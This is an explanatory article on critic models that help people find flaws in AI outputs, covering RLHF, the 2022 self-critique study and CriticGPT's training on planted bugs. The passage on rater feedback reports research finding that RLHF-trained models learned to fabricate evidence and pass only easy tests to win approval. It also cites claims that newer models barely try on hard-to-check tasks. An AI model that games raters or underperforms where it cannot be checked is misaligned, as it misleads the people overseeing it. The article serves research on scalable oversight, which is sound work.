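# Adversarial self-critique: how critic models are trained to find flaws in AI outputs, and how well they work

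## What is a critic model, and why train one?

A critic model, or critic, is a language model trained to write critiques, which describe what is wrong with a particular answer. The answer comes from a generator, which may be another language model or the same model in another role. Developers began training critics in the early 2020s because they expected language models to produce work that people could no longer judge reliably on their own. Methods for supervising such work are called scalable oversight. Using a critic is one of the simpler methods, because a person still judges the answer, using the critic's list of suspected flaws.

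### Learning from human ratings

Modern chatbots get much of their behaviour from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, often by picking the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because paying people to read every answer during training would cost too much. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number. Finally, the original model, or generator, writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring answers more likely.

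The reward in this loop is a prediction of what a rater would think, not a direct measure of correctness. If raters regularly miss some kind of error, the reward model learns to give high scores to outputs that contain it. The generator can then improve its score by making errors that raters overlook, as well as by being correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. After training, raters approved of programs 14.3 percentage points more often, though the programs were barely more correct. On the reading task, with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences, raters accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7%. The models had learned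 to cherry-pick or fabricate evidence for wrong choices, and to write less readable programs that passed the simple tests raters tend to try. The time limits were tight, and the programming reward deliberately required programs to pass only the two easiest tests, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other systems. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher describes much stronger models from 2026 that also aim at apparent success and seem barely to try on tasks that are very hard to check, though this is one user's impression and not a measured result.

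OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) pointed out that RLHF assumes people can judge a model's work accurately, but that nobody can easily find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper.

### What a critic reads and writes

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) defines a critic as a model that takes a question and an answer as input and writes text pointing out errors in the answer, with each comment attached to a quoted passage so that the reader knows where to look. CriticGPT, the paper's own critic for computer code, fits this definition closely.

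A reward model can read the same input, but it returns only a score. A low score is a sign that something may be wrong, but it gives a rater nothing specific to check. A verifier judges whether an answer is correct. Some verifiers write out their reasoning before the verdict, which makes them similar to critics, but a critic's main purpose is to name the flaw.

The word "critic" has an older, unrelated meaning in reinforcement learning. In "actor-critic" methods, the critic is a value function, which estimates how much reward the model can expect from its current situation. The training algorithm compares the actual outcome with this estimate to determine whether an action went better or worse than expected. The estimate is a number that no rater reads. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic with proximal policy optimisation, which normally includes a value function of this kind, so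 one training run can involve critics in both senses.

### A worked example

One task in McAleese and colleagues is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution converts the path to its absolute form and checks whether the result starts with "/safedir". This check has an easily missed flaw. It accepts "/safedir_other/secrets.txt", which also starts with "/safedir" but is in a neighbouring folder.

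A useful critique would include the line with the test and a comment such as "This compares characters, not folders, so /safedir_other/secrets.txt passes. Compare whole folder names instead." The reader can confirm the bug in a minute by calling the function with that path.

A critique that the function's name is not very descriptive might be correct, but it would be trivial because a better name would not protect any files.

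A false critique might read, "An attacker can get out with /safedir/../etc/passwd, because the code never removes the '..' step." This sounds expert, and many programs do have that vulnerability, but this one converts the input to an absolute path first. That reduces the string to "/etc/passwd", which the function rejects. A rater in a hurry could easily believe the critique and mark the code down for a fault it does not have.

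CriticGPT picked out the right line and warned about similarly named folders and about symbolic links, which are shortcuts to other places in the file system. It suggested comparing the common part of the two paths, which solves the folder problem but not the symbolic-link problem, because Python's absolute-path function does not follow links. It also raised other issues, such as the code opening files only for reading, and McAleese and colleagues concede that it overstated how serious these were.

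This bug also occurs in real software. CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known faults, has a rule for the same mistake in Java, *Partial path traversal vulnerability*. INCIBE, a Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists the bug in *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), with a high severity rating, in a file server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to files and tools.

### Precision and recall

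Suppose a program contains 10 bugs and a critic reports 8 flaws. Six are real and two are false alarms, so the critic misses four bugs. Its precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of real flaws that it reports, is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

A critic can raise its recall by listing more problems, but this tends to lower its precision. If it extended its list to 20 items and caught 9 of the 10 bugs, recall would rise to 90% and precision would drop to 45%. McAleese and colleagues found throughout their project that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include an invented problem or a quibble.

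Measuring recall requires a full count of the real bugs, which nobody has for ordinary code. This is one reason researchers plant bugs at known locations. Precision, taken literally, doesn't penalize trivial comments, so a critic that only remarked on function names could score 100%. McAleese and colleagues therefore asked their raters separately about quibbles and invented problems, and also asked them to judge the overall quality of each critique.

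### Four uses

Critic models were first used to help human raters, who read the critique before they score an answer. Researchers hope that better ratings will produce a better reward model and, eventually, a better generator.

The generator can also use a critique to write a revised answer. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a separate critic trained for this purpose. The critic is rewarded for discrimination (telling correct answers from incorrect ones) and for feedback that helps the generator.

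In a third arrangement, no person reads the critique, and the critic's judgement becomes the reward in training. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reviews earlier work on models that supply their own rewards and verifiers, and notes that these can help when they are grounded by training or by labelled data.

Finally, a critic can review finished work. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, then asked people to recheck the answers where it flagged a possible problem.

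The harm from a critic's mistake depends on how the critic is used. A false alarm wastes a human rater's time, but during revision it may lead the generator to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Missed errors probably do the most harm when the critic supplies the reward, because training then pushes the generator towards those errors, as happens when human raters miss them.

### "Adversarial" and "self"

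People call critics adversarial for several reasons, and not all of them apply to every system. Any critic is adversarial in the weak sense that its job is to look for faults. The training examples may also be adversarial, in that they are designed to get past a critic. Contractors working for McAleese and colleagues planted bugs in code and had to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not enforce this strictly. Finally, the critic and the model it critiques may have opposed rewards, so that one gains when the other loses. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a contest to rank models, without training them. The critic wins a round if its objection to an answer holds up, and the answering model wins if the objection fails. CriticGPT had no such opponent in training, and its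 reward came from a model of how people rated critiques.

"Self" is also used loosely. In strict self-critique, a model criticises its own answers, as in constitutional AI, where it checks and revises them against a list of written principles. Other critics are separate models that started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a partly trained model) as the generator, as CriticGPT and ChatGPT did. Others only belong to the same family as the generator, such as a larger or smaller model from the same developer. The more closely the critic and generator are related, the more reason there is to worry about shared blind spots, which are errors that both miss.

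### Is checking easier than finding?

A critic is useful only if people can tell whether a flaw it points out is real, even when they could not have found the flaw themselves. The file example meets this condition because finding the bug requires thinking of a neighbouring folder, while confirming it takes one function call.

Supporters usually make the broader claim that evaluation is easier than generation. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Jan Leike, 2022), written while Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI, gives the fullest case. Leike notes that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Spectators can follow who is winning a match they could never play in, buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers can assess work in far less time than it took to do. Leike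 also cites peer review. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet two committees given the same papers agreed on 77% of decisions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a conference accepts about a quarter of its papers, two committees choosing at random at that rate would already agree more than 60% of the time.

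*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) offers a reason why evaluating a solution is generally easier than generating one. Generating means searching through a vast number of possibilities, while evaluating means looking at one. Anybody who can check solutions can in principle produce them by proposing candidates and testing each, so the extra work is the search. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike extends the idea to critics, saying that AI help makes a person's evaluation easier and that evaluating the helper should be easier still.

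There are clear exceptions, and Leike gives some himself. Writing your signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

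Most of these examples, however, involve judging a whole answer, while someone reading a critique only has to check the specific flaws it points out. Checking a claim that one date in an essay is wrong, for example, is usually faster than checking the entire essay. Marro and colleagues build their method on this difference. They call a task domain "witness-admitting" if wrong answers contain errors that somebody can confirm from a short piece of evidence, such as a failing test or a counterexample to one step of a 50-page proof. A confirmed error shows that the answer is wrong, but an answer may still be wrong if the critic finds no errors.

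Even this narrower premise fails under some conditions. No short excerpt can settle a matter of taste. Some flaws appear only when the code runs, and a reviewer cannot safely run a program that they suspect might break out of its sandbox. Leike thinks rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding what is hidden in it. A malicious author can also exploit what the reviewer does not know. For example, someone can plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness during training, and a reviewer unaware of this would see harmless code. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* also points out that judging the items in an answer key or a test suite one by one does not reveal missing items.

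When nobody can supply evidence for a piece of work, Leike proposes discarding it, since a critic can at least point out that the evidence is missing. Marro and colleagues have a similar rule that lets a critic win by showing that an answer skips steps a reader would need. As a result, some correct work is discarded too.

The critic still has to find the flaw, which gets harder as generators improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions. On mathematics problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak generator, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The verifier and the stronger generator belong to the same family, which may have lowered the second figure, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same decline. Weak generators contradict themselves, while strong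 ones tend to make an early mistake and then reason from it consistently, so their wrong solutions read well.

Models may not always be better at checking answers than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one evaluation that found Qwen-2 models no better at checking than at producing answers to factual questions. It also cites an evaluation in which models were better at generation than verification, but argues that this involved a different class of task. The verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were prompted general-purpose models with no special training in finding faults.

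## Can a model be taught to state the flaws it can detect?

OpenAI published the first large study of trained critics in June 2022. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques, using thousands of examples written by people. They tested whether the models' critiques helped people find flaws, and compared how well a model could tell that an answer was bad with how well it could explain why.

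### One model for every task

Most of the work used summaries. Paid contractors read a short story, a Wikipedia article or a web page and wrote questions about it, such as "Summarize the story's setting." In one example, a king in the story turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The answer described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the video game.

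The model learned to do five things:

- answer the question
- say whether an answer contains any flaw, yes or no
- write a critique of an answer
- say whether a critique is valid and helpful
- revise an answer, either with a critique to work from or without one

Most of these tasks start from a model's output, so the team collected its data in rounds. Labellers first wrote questions and answers. A model trained on those produced new answers, which labellers rated, criticised and rewrote. The next model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each answer, and labellers marked the helpful ones. Labellers had to limit each critique they wrote to one specific problem and give it a severity grade from "minor" to "critical". For summaries alone, the final training set contained 15,277 critiques and 41,724 judgements of critiques.

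The training was supervised, so the model learned to predict what the labeller had written. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a critic trained this way is unlikely to raise a point that no labeller would have raised. McAleese and colleagues later trained CriticGPT with reinforcement learning rather than imitation alone.

A single model learned all five tasks. If the generator and the critic were separate models, a missed flaw might only mean that the critic was weaker or had learned different facts. With joint training, Saunders and colleagues expected that any mistake the model "knows about" as a generator would also be known to it as a critic. This makes it fair to compare the model's ability to detect flaws with its ability to explain them, although the comparison leaves out errors that the model misses in every role.

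### Did the critiques help people find flaws?

In the main experiment, labellers received a passage, a question and an answer, and wrote as many critiques as they could. Half of them also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by how helpful the model rated them, and could adopt any of these with a click. Some answers came from the model, some from a labeller answering honestly, and some from the same labeller trying to mislead with a serious flaw that would be hard to spot.

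With the model's help, labellers found about 50% more flaws, and the extra writing accounted for the extra time they took. Labellers found something wrong with the model's own answers 54% of the time without help and 78% of the time with it, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional critiques concerned minor problems, especially missing information, but labellers also found more serious flaws.

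Labellers with help might have listed more flaws only because they accepted bad critiques. The misleading answers offer a stronger test, since the people who wrote them knew what was wrong with them. Labellers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it, so even with help they missed more than half. (The paper summarises this as 50% more often, but the increase is about two-thirds.) The writers of the misleading answers also judged 71% of the critiques from assisted labellers to be valid, against 73% from unaided ones, so the extra critiques were not noticeably worse.

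Some of these flaws were simple. The Alignment Forum post *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, by a former colleague of the team, describes one picked at random. The misleading answer claimed that soldiers came to take a character's mother in the winter of 1990, and the model correctly objected that they took her father. An unaided labeller also caught the error.

The experiment measured whether people found flaws, not whether they judged answers more accurately. Saunders and colleagues had first asked labellers to choose the better of two answers, and treated the combined opinion of five people as the correct answer. Critiques written by humans improved accuracy, but the gain from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise, and the team dropped that design. Critiques also had little room to help with summaries, since a person can check one in about ten minutes.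 The Alignment Forum post called the results a promising sign of life but not yet a convincing demonstration, which seems right.

### Larger models and revised answers

Saunders and colleagues trained five models of differing capability and had each criticise its own answers. More capable models wrote answers that were harder to fault, and the share in which labellers found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest. Labellers still rated the stronger models' critiques of their own answers as helpful more often. The best critic also did better than InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with no training in critique, but remained well behind human critics.

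The evidence for this trend has some weaknesses. The training data contained more critiques of strong models' answers, which could have slightly favoured those models, and the results were less consistent on artificial tasks such as addition. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think critiques would always improve with scale.

They also checked whether a model could use its own critiques to improve its answers. Because a model might improve an answer just by getting a second try, they included a baseline in which it revised the answer without a critique. Only large models gained from revising, with or without a critique. Critiques added a clear benefit only when the model wrote several and worked from the one it scored as most helpful. With that method, labellers preferred the revision to the original about 60% of the time.

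Writing several critiques takes extra computation. The results were possibly even better when the model instead wrote eight revisions without a critique and chose the best. The critiques contained useful information, but writing them may not have been the most efficient way to improve a summary.

### Generation, discrimination and critique

The most original part of the study asks whether models can put into words all the flaws they can detect. Telling good answers from bad ones and writing critiques are different skills, so Saunders and colleagues needed a common scale for them. They used each skill to choose among several answers to the same question, and measured the quality of the answer chosen:

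- **G (generation)** is the average quality of one answer, with no choosing.
- **D (discrimination)** is the quality when the model writes N answers and picks the one it considers least likely to be flawed.
- **C (critique)** is the quality when the model writes N answers and a critique of each. A person judges how valid and severe each critique is, and the answer with the least damaging critique wins.

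The main results use N = 2. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, so G is 50%. If the model writes two independent answers, both will be correct 25% of the time and both wrong 25% of the time. The choice matters only in the other 50% of cases, where one is right and one is wrong. A perfect chooser would therefore pick a correct answer 75% of the time.

If the model's yes-or-no judgement favours the right answer in 80% of these mixed pairs, D is 25% + (80% of 50%) = 65%.

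For C, suppose the critic identifies the real flaw in the wrong answer in only 20% of mixed pairs. In those pairs, the person confirms the flaw and chooses the other answer. In the remaining 80%, the critiques are worthless, so the person rejects them and guesses at random, which is right half the time. The person chooses correctly in 20% + 40% = 60% of mixed pairs, so C is 25% + (60% of 50%) = 55%.

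In this example, critiques improve on unaided generation by 5 points, and discrimination improves on it by 15. The paper calls the 10-point difference between discrimination (D) and critiques (C) the CD gap. The model often favours the right answer without being able to show a person what is wrong with the other one.

Measuring C requires judging the critiques, which is easiest when each one makes a claim that is simple to check. One of the paper's artificial tasks is to add two six-digit numbers. For 505579 + 900050, the model answers 1505629, and the critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. To check this, you only need that column, where 5 + 9 = 14, and the one to its right, where 0 + 0 cannot produce a carry. The critique is correct, and the sum is 1405629. On tasks like this, a short program served as the oracle and judged both answers and critiques.

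### What the comparison found

Choosing answers by discrimination or by critique gave better results than not choosing, except where a model could not do the task at all. On summaries, choosing by discrimination worked better than choosing by critique. The gap was about the same at every model size because larger models improved at both discrimination and critique. Discrimination also worked better on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model assigns true or false to variables so that every clause of a formula holds. A critique in this puzzle names a clause that fails.

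C was instead higher than D on addition, alphabetizing words and multiple-choice reading questions. It would be odd if models could explain flaws that they could not detect, and Saunders and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from how they measured C. A critic that is unsure which digit is wrong can guess, and the oracle will reject a bad guess, but the oracle does not check the model's yes-or-no judgements. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, C can overstate what the model could do without a reliable judge.

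The gap on summaries also calls for caution, because labellers supplied the measure of quality and the assistance experiment had already shown how much they miss. A model can also detect a bad answer without identifying a particular flaw. For example, it might recognise a careless labeller's writing style and guess that the answer has a problem, which would raise D even though the model had no flaw to report.

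Two further tests suggest that chance variation in the quality of critiques doesn't fully explain the gap. When people saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one, they chose better answers, but still not as good as those the model chose by discrimination. In the second test, the model scored its own critiques of paired honest and misleading answers, with no human judge. Comparing the strongest critique of each answer never identified the misleading one as reliably as the model's direct yes-or-no judgement. Generating more critiques improved accuracy at first, but it then seemed to level off below the accuracy of the direct judgement.

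Saunders and colleagues give a reason to keep critiques even if discrimination works better. Developers could train generators on the yes-or-no score alone, but that score, like a reward model's, inherits the labellers' mistakes. If no labeller knows about a common security hole, the score will not reflect it, though a critic could still point it out for a person to confirm.

### Do newer models detect more than they say?

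Much of the recent evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether it has made a mistake. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with the model's own stated confidence on solutions to mathematics problems. Each method's score is how often it rates a random wrong solution as more suspect than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. For a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 0.95 and the stated confidence scored 0.67. On average, the model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right.

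The size of the effect is uncertain. A smaller analysis in the same paper gives this model a full-solution score of 0.80, and cross-validated scores across nine models ranged from 0.67 to 0.98. A probe is trained on solutions labelled right or wrong. Its success shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but the model may be unable to use that information or locate the error. Asking Qwen2.5-3B to try again lowered its accuracy by 3 percentage points, and asking only after wrong answers raised it by just 1.

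Some of this hidden knowledge is visible in the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did not, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe scored 0.96 on the same questions, while the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" already scored 0.89. The model favoured "yes" so strongly that differences in how well the conclusions were supported did not change its answer. A single adjustment to the threshold for answering "yes" raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

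A bad threshold cannot explain the gap that Saunders and colleagues found between a model having a useful score and stating the reason for it. They used the same kind of probability to measure discrimination and only compared answers to the same question, so a general tendency to answer "yes" would cancel out.

Planted errors can make silent detection look more common than it is. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes into models' written reasoning on school mathematics problems. Three DeepSeek-R1 models left the mistake uncorrected but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected it in fewer than 6%, compared with 42.7% for Qwen3-4B. Without planted mistakes, models gave a right answer after wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of problems. Even the model with the highest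 rate gave a wrong answer after wrong reasoning about eight times as often.

These studies compare internal signals with stated confidence or silent recovery, neither of which is a critique. Work on generative reward models comes closer to the 2022 comparison, because these models write critiques of two answers before choosing the better one. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the critiques behind correct choices against critiques written by people. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was judged flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In some of these cases the model may have detected a flaw but failed to explain it. In others it chose correctly by luck, since a guess between two answers is right half the time. The method can also count a sound objection as flawed if the human critic did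 not raise it.

Stronger models do better when the flaw is easy to locate. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment plans from machine learning papers and made a second version of each with one methodological flaw. Models saw both versions and chose the sounder one, once in each order. Where a model chose correctly in only one order, the researchers checked the reasons it gave for the correct choice. Claude Opus 4.6 named the planted flaw in 92% of these cases and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 76%, so they could state most of the flaws they detected. However, the edit typically changed only 2% of the text, so comparing the two versions largely revealed where the flaw was. The ability is also fragile, because in each of these cases the model chose the flawed plan when the order was reversed.

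A model can locate an error and still fail to tell flawed text from correct text. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one without. The most common failure was to report an error in both. In an average of 70% of these failures, the model correctly identified the wrong sentence in the faulty note. A reader who saw only that critique would find it useful, without knowing that the model had also reported an error in the correct note.

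### Learning from human reasons today

Developers still train models on critiques written by people, but they now use other methods too. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split human critiques into separate reasons and measured how many of them 19 models reproduced. The best models reproduced only about 40%. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred the same answer as the human expert. o3 pointed out that the other answer broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini praised the preferred answer's emoji and its claim to be under 100 characters, and matched none of the expert's four reasons.

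The team then trained a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only when it made the right choice and gave reasons that matched the human ones. The share of human reasons it reproduced rose from 25% to 37%. Training on the choice alone made the reasons worse. Training can evidently bring a model's stated reasons closer to people's, though the model still missed most of the human reasons.

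Human critiques are expensive, so researchers also look for ways to train with fewer of them. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had human critiques for only 12,000 of their 60,000 pairs of answers, and used them to train a helper model that writes a checklist of the points a good critique should cover. During the main model's training, a second helper marks whether its critique covers, misses or misstates each point. The main model earns extra reward for a better critique if it also chose the right answer. This approach beat the 2022 method, plain supervised training on the human critiques, on seven benchmarks. However, those benchmarks test which answer a model prefers, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the model states more of the flaws it detects.

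## What did training on planted bugs achieve?

CriticGPT, which OpenAI published in June 2024, learned from people's ratings of critiques, much as ChatGPT had learned from ratings of answers. This method works only if raters can tell a good critique from a bad one, which they often can't do when the program is unfamiliar. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors put a bug into the program first, so that the rater knew at least one bug a good critique should mention.

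### How the training worked

The programs came from ChatGPT's training data. The team took answers that were at least half Python and kept the largest block of code in each. Contractors then edited the code to add a subtle bug. In one example, a function returned a list of n separate empty lists, and the contractor replaced its body with `[[]] * n`. The output looks the same when printed, but the new version repeats a single list n times, so anything later added to one list appears in all of them.

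After adding a bug, the contractor described it as if they had found it while reviewing somebody else's code. The rule that an existing critic should miss the bug in at least one of three attempts was lenient, because a critic that catches a bug 80% of the time will still miss it at least once in three attempts about half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 49%). Even so, the adversarial step made the bugs noticeably harder to find, for both the research team and critics. The team updated the critic twice during the project, so contractors designed many bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

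The same contractor then compared three model-written critiques of the program with their own description of the bug. They scored each of the four from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it contained a quibble or a fake problem, and how good it was overall. Contractors tended to overrate their own critique, though they occasionally preferred a model's.

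A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model would score highly. The critic received no direct reward for catching the planted bug. Catching it helped only because contractors who knew about the bug gave higher ratings to critiques that mentioned it.

Some of the programs used in training contained no planted bug. McAleese and colleagues say the large majority were tampered with, but their figures for the length of the data imply about 7,300 tampered programs and 5,700 unmodified ones.

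### Why a known bug helps the raters

A rater has little evidence for judging which critique of ordinary code is better. One critique may make an obscure claim that the rater cannot confirm, and another may leave out an important bug that the rater also missed. The rater can then end up choosing by style. Many ordinary answers also contain no serious bug, so comparing critiques of them teaches a critic little about finding serious bugs.

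When a bug has been planted, raters can say fairly definitely whether a critique mentioned it. Contractors agreed far more on this than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained a quibble. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better overall when they had a reference bug to check for. They often disagreed when comparing critiques of poorly rated ChatGPT code without one.

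As a check, McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on ratings of unmodified code, and these critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. This evidence is weaker than the main results because GPT-4 replaced the human raters here. The team suspects that disagreement among contractors produced a worse reward model, but they did not rule out other explanations, such as the critics having been trained on fewer serious bugs.

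### Choosing among 28 critiques

PPO made the critic cautious. It wrote short critiques with few false alarms, but it also left out real problems. The team compensated with a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS), which runs each time somebody uses the critic:

1. The procedure forces the critic to start by quoting a passage from the program, so that it has to comment on something. The critic writes four versions.
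2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the procedure keeps the best two.
3. The critic must quote and comment on another passage in each of these, again in four versions, which gives eight new critiques. The procedure keeps the best two and repeats this step until it has completed four rounds in all.
4. From all 28 critiques (4 + 8 + 8 + 8), the procedure picks the one with the highest total of reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

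The size of the bonus determines how long the chosen critique is. If a critique of two passages has a reward score of 1.0 and a critique of five passages has a score of 0.7, a bonus of 0.05 per passage puts the short one ahead, 1.10 to 0.95. A bonus of 0.2 puts the long one ahead, 1.7 to 1.4. Developers can therefore trade precision for recall without retraining the critic. The standard version of CriticGPT used a middle setting, which produced four quoted passages on average, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for collecting ratings. The same search made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but it could not make them as precise as CriticGPT's.

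### Results on planted bugs

For comparison, contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers wrote their own critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could also decline a task, and did so 4% of the time.

ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught many more planted bugs than these reviewers, and CriticGPT caught the most. (McAleese and colleagues chart the rates without giving exact percentages.) Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The team thought this was mainly because people working alone listed fewer problems. Some contractors also didn't know particular Python libraries, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. McAleese and colleagues accept that better human reviewers exist, but these were the people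 who supplied ChatGPT's ratings.

The team also trained critics of several sizes to measure how much training on planted bugs helped. Larger models missed fewer bugs even without it. If that trend continued, an ordinary ChatGPT-style model would need about 30 times more computation in pretraining, the initial stage of learning from text, to match CriticGPT run without FSBS. This estimate is a simple extrapolation and applies only to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on.

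McAleese and colleagues also ran an experiment related to the gap between detecting a flaw and stating it, which Saunders and colleagues had measured in 2022. They trained classifiers to judge whether someone had tampered with a program, then looked at the 10% of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of these cases. However, the classifier and the critic were separately trained models, so the result is weak evidence of how many flaws a single model can detect but doesn't state.

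### Results on natural bugs

The second test used bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that a rater had caught during ordinary work. Two versions of the headline result are in circulation. The paper's abstract gives a 63% preference for CriticGPT's critiques over human ones, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the accompanying web post, gives 63% over ChatGPT's. Both are correct, because the two comparisons happened to give almost the same result:

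| Comparison on natural bugs | Share preferring the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against people | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| People with CriticGPT against people alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

The more usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide, but would still lie above 50%.

CriticGPT's advantage over people was much smaller on these natural bugs than on planted ones, partly because a person had already caught every bug in the set, which excluded those that people tend to miss. CriticGPT had also adapted to planted bugs. Without FSBS, its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's, and the team found that it had learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. ChatGPT had also received more training overall. Compared with a version of ChatGPT whose training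 was closer in scale, CriticGPT without FSBS had better precision and recall on natural bugs. Training on planted bugs therefore helped CriticGPT find natural ones, but it narrowed the range of errors it looked for, and FSBS was needed to make up some of the loss.

False alarms remained common. CriticGPT invented problems and quibbled less than ChatGPT did, but much more than people did.

Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote critiques with fewer invented problems than CriticGPT produced alone. They started from a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They kept many, deleted many and less often added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, so the contractors contributed mostly by filtering. In its web post, OpenAI says that people with CriticGPT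 outperform unaided people 60% of the time. This figure is the share of comparisons in which another contractor preferred the assisted critique, and it does not measure how often anyone judged a program correctly.

One experiment did measure that. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic, without FSBS, gave no significant help. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the setup put the critic at a disadvantage, because they had generated many solutions to find pairs that people would struggle to tell apart, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique.

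### The answers that raters had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues used CriticGPT without FSBS to recheck supposedly flawless ChatGPT answers, mostly on tasks that did not involve code. In 24% of the cases where the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique thought it had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly low ratings.

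The 24% and 6% rates come from different groups of answers, so they don't show that critiques made people four times as likely to notice a serious flaw. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers that no critic had filtered. A second rater might find 60 bad answers in a batch of 1,000. If the critic flagged 250 answers, including all 60 of those, the rate among flagged answers would be 24% even if nobody read the critiques.

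The critiques probably helped both by directing attention to suspicious answers and by explaining what was wrong with them. They may also have led some contractors to lower a rating for a fault that was not there. The experiment cannot separate these effects, but it suggests that a critic is useful for deciding which old ratings to recheck, including outside the subject it trained on. Starting with the critiques that the reward model scored highest raised the chance of finding a problem and lowered the rate of invented problems.

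### What the project left untested

The tampered programs were short, averaging about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 95% were no longer than 660. The critic never had to search through several files, and the team did not study bugs that arise from many scattered lines.

A larger omission is that McAleese and colleagues did not test whether ratings made with a critic's help produce a better generator. They assumed so, because training generators both with and without the critic's help would have cost too much. They note that the assumption could fail because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce others, and if it makes the same mistake consistently, that mistake can affect what the generator learns.

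OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was starting to build similar critics into its rating process. CriticGPT influenced the company's later code reviewer, but *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) says CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

### How different are planted errors from real ones?

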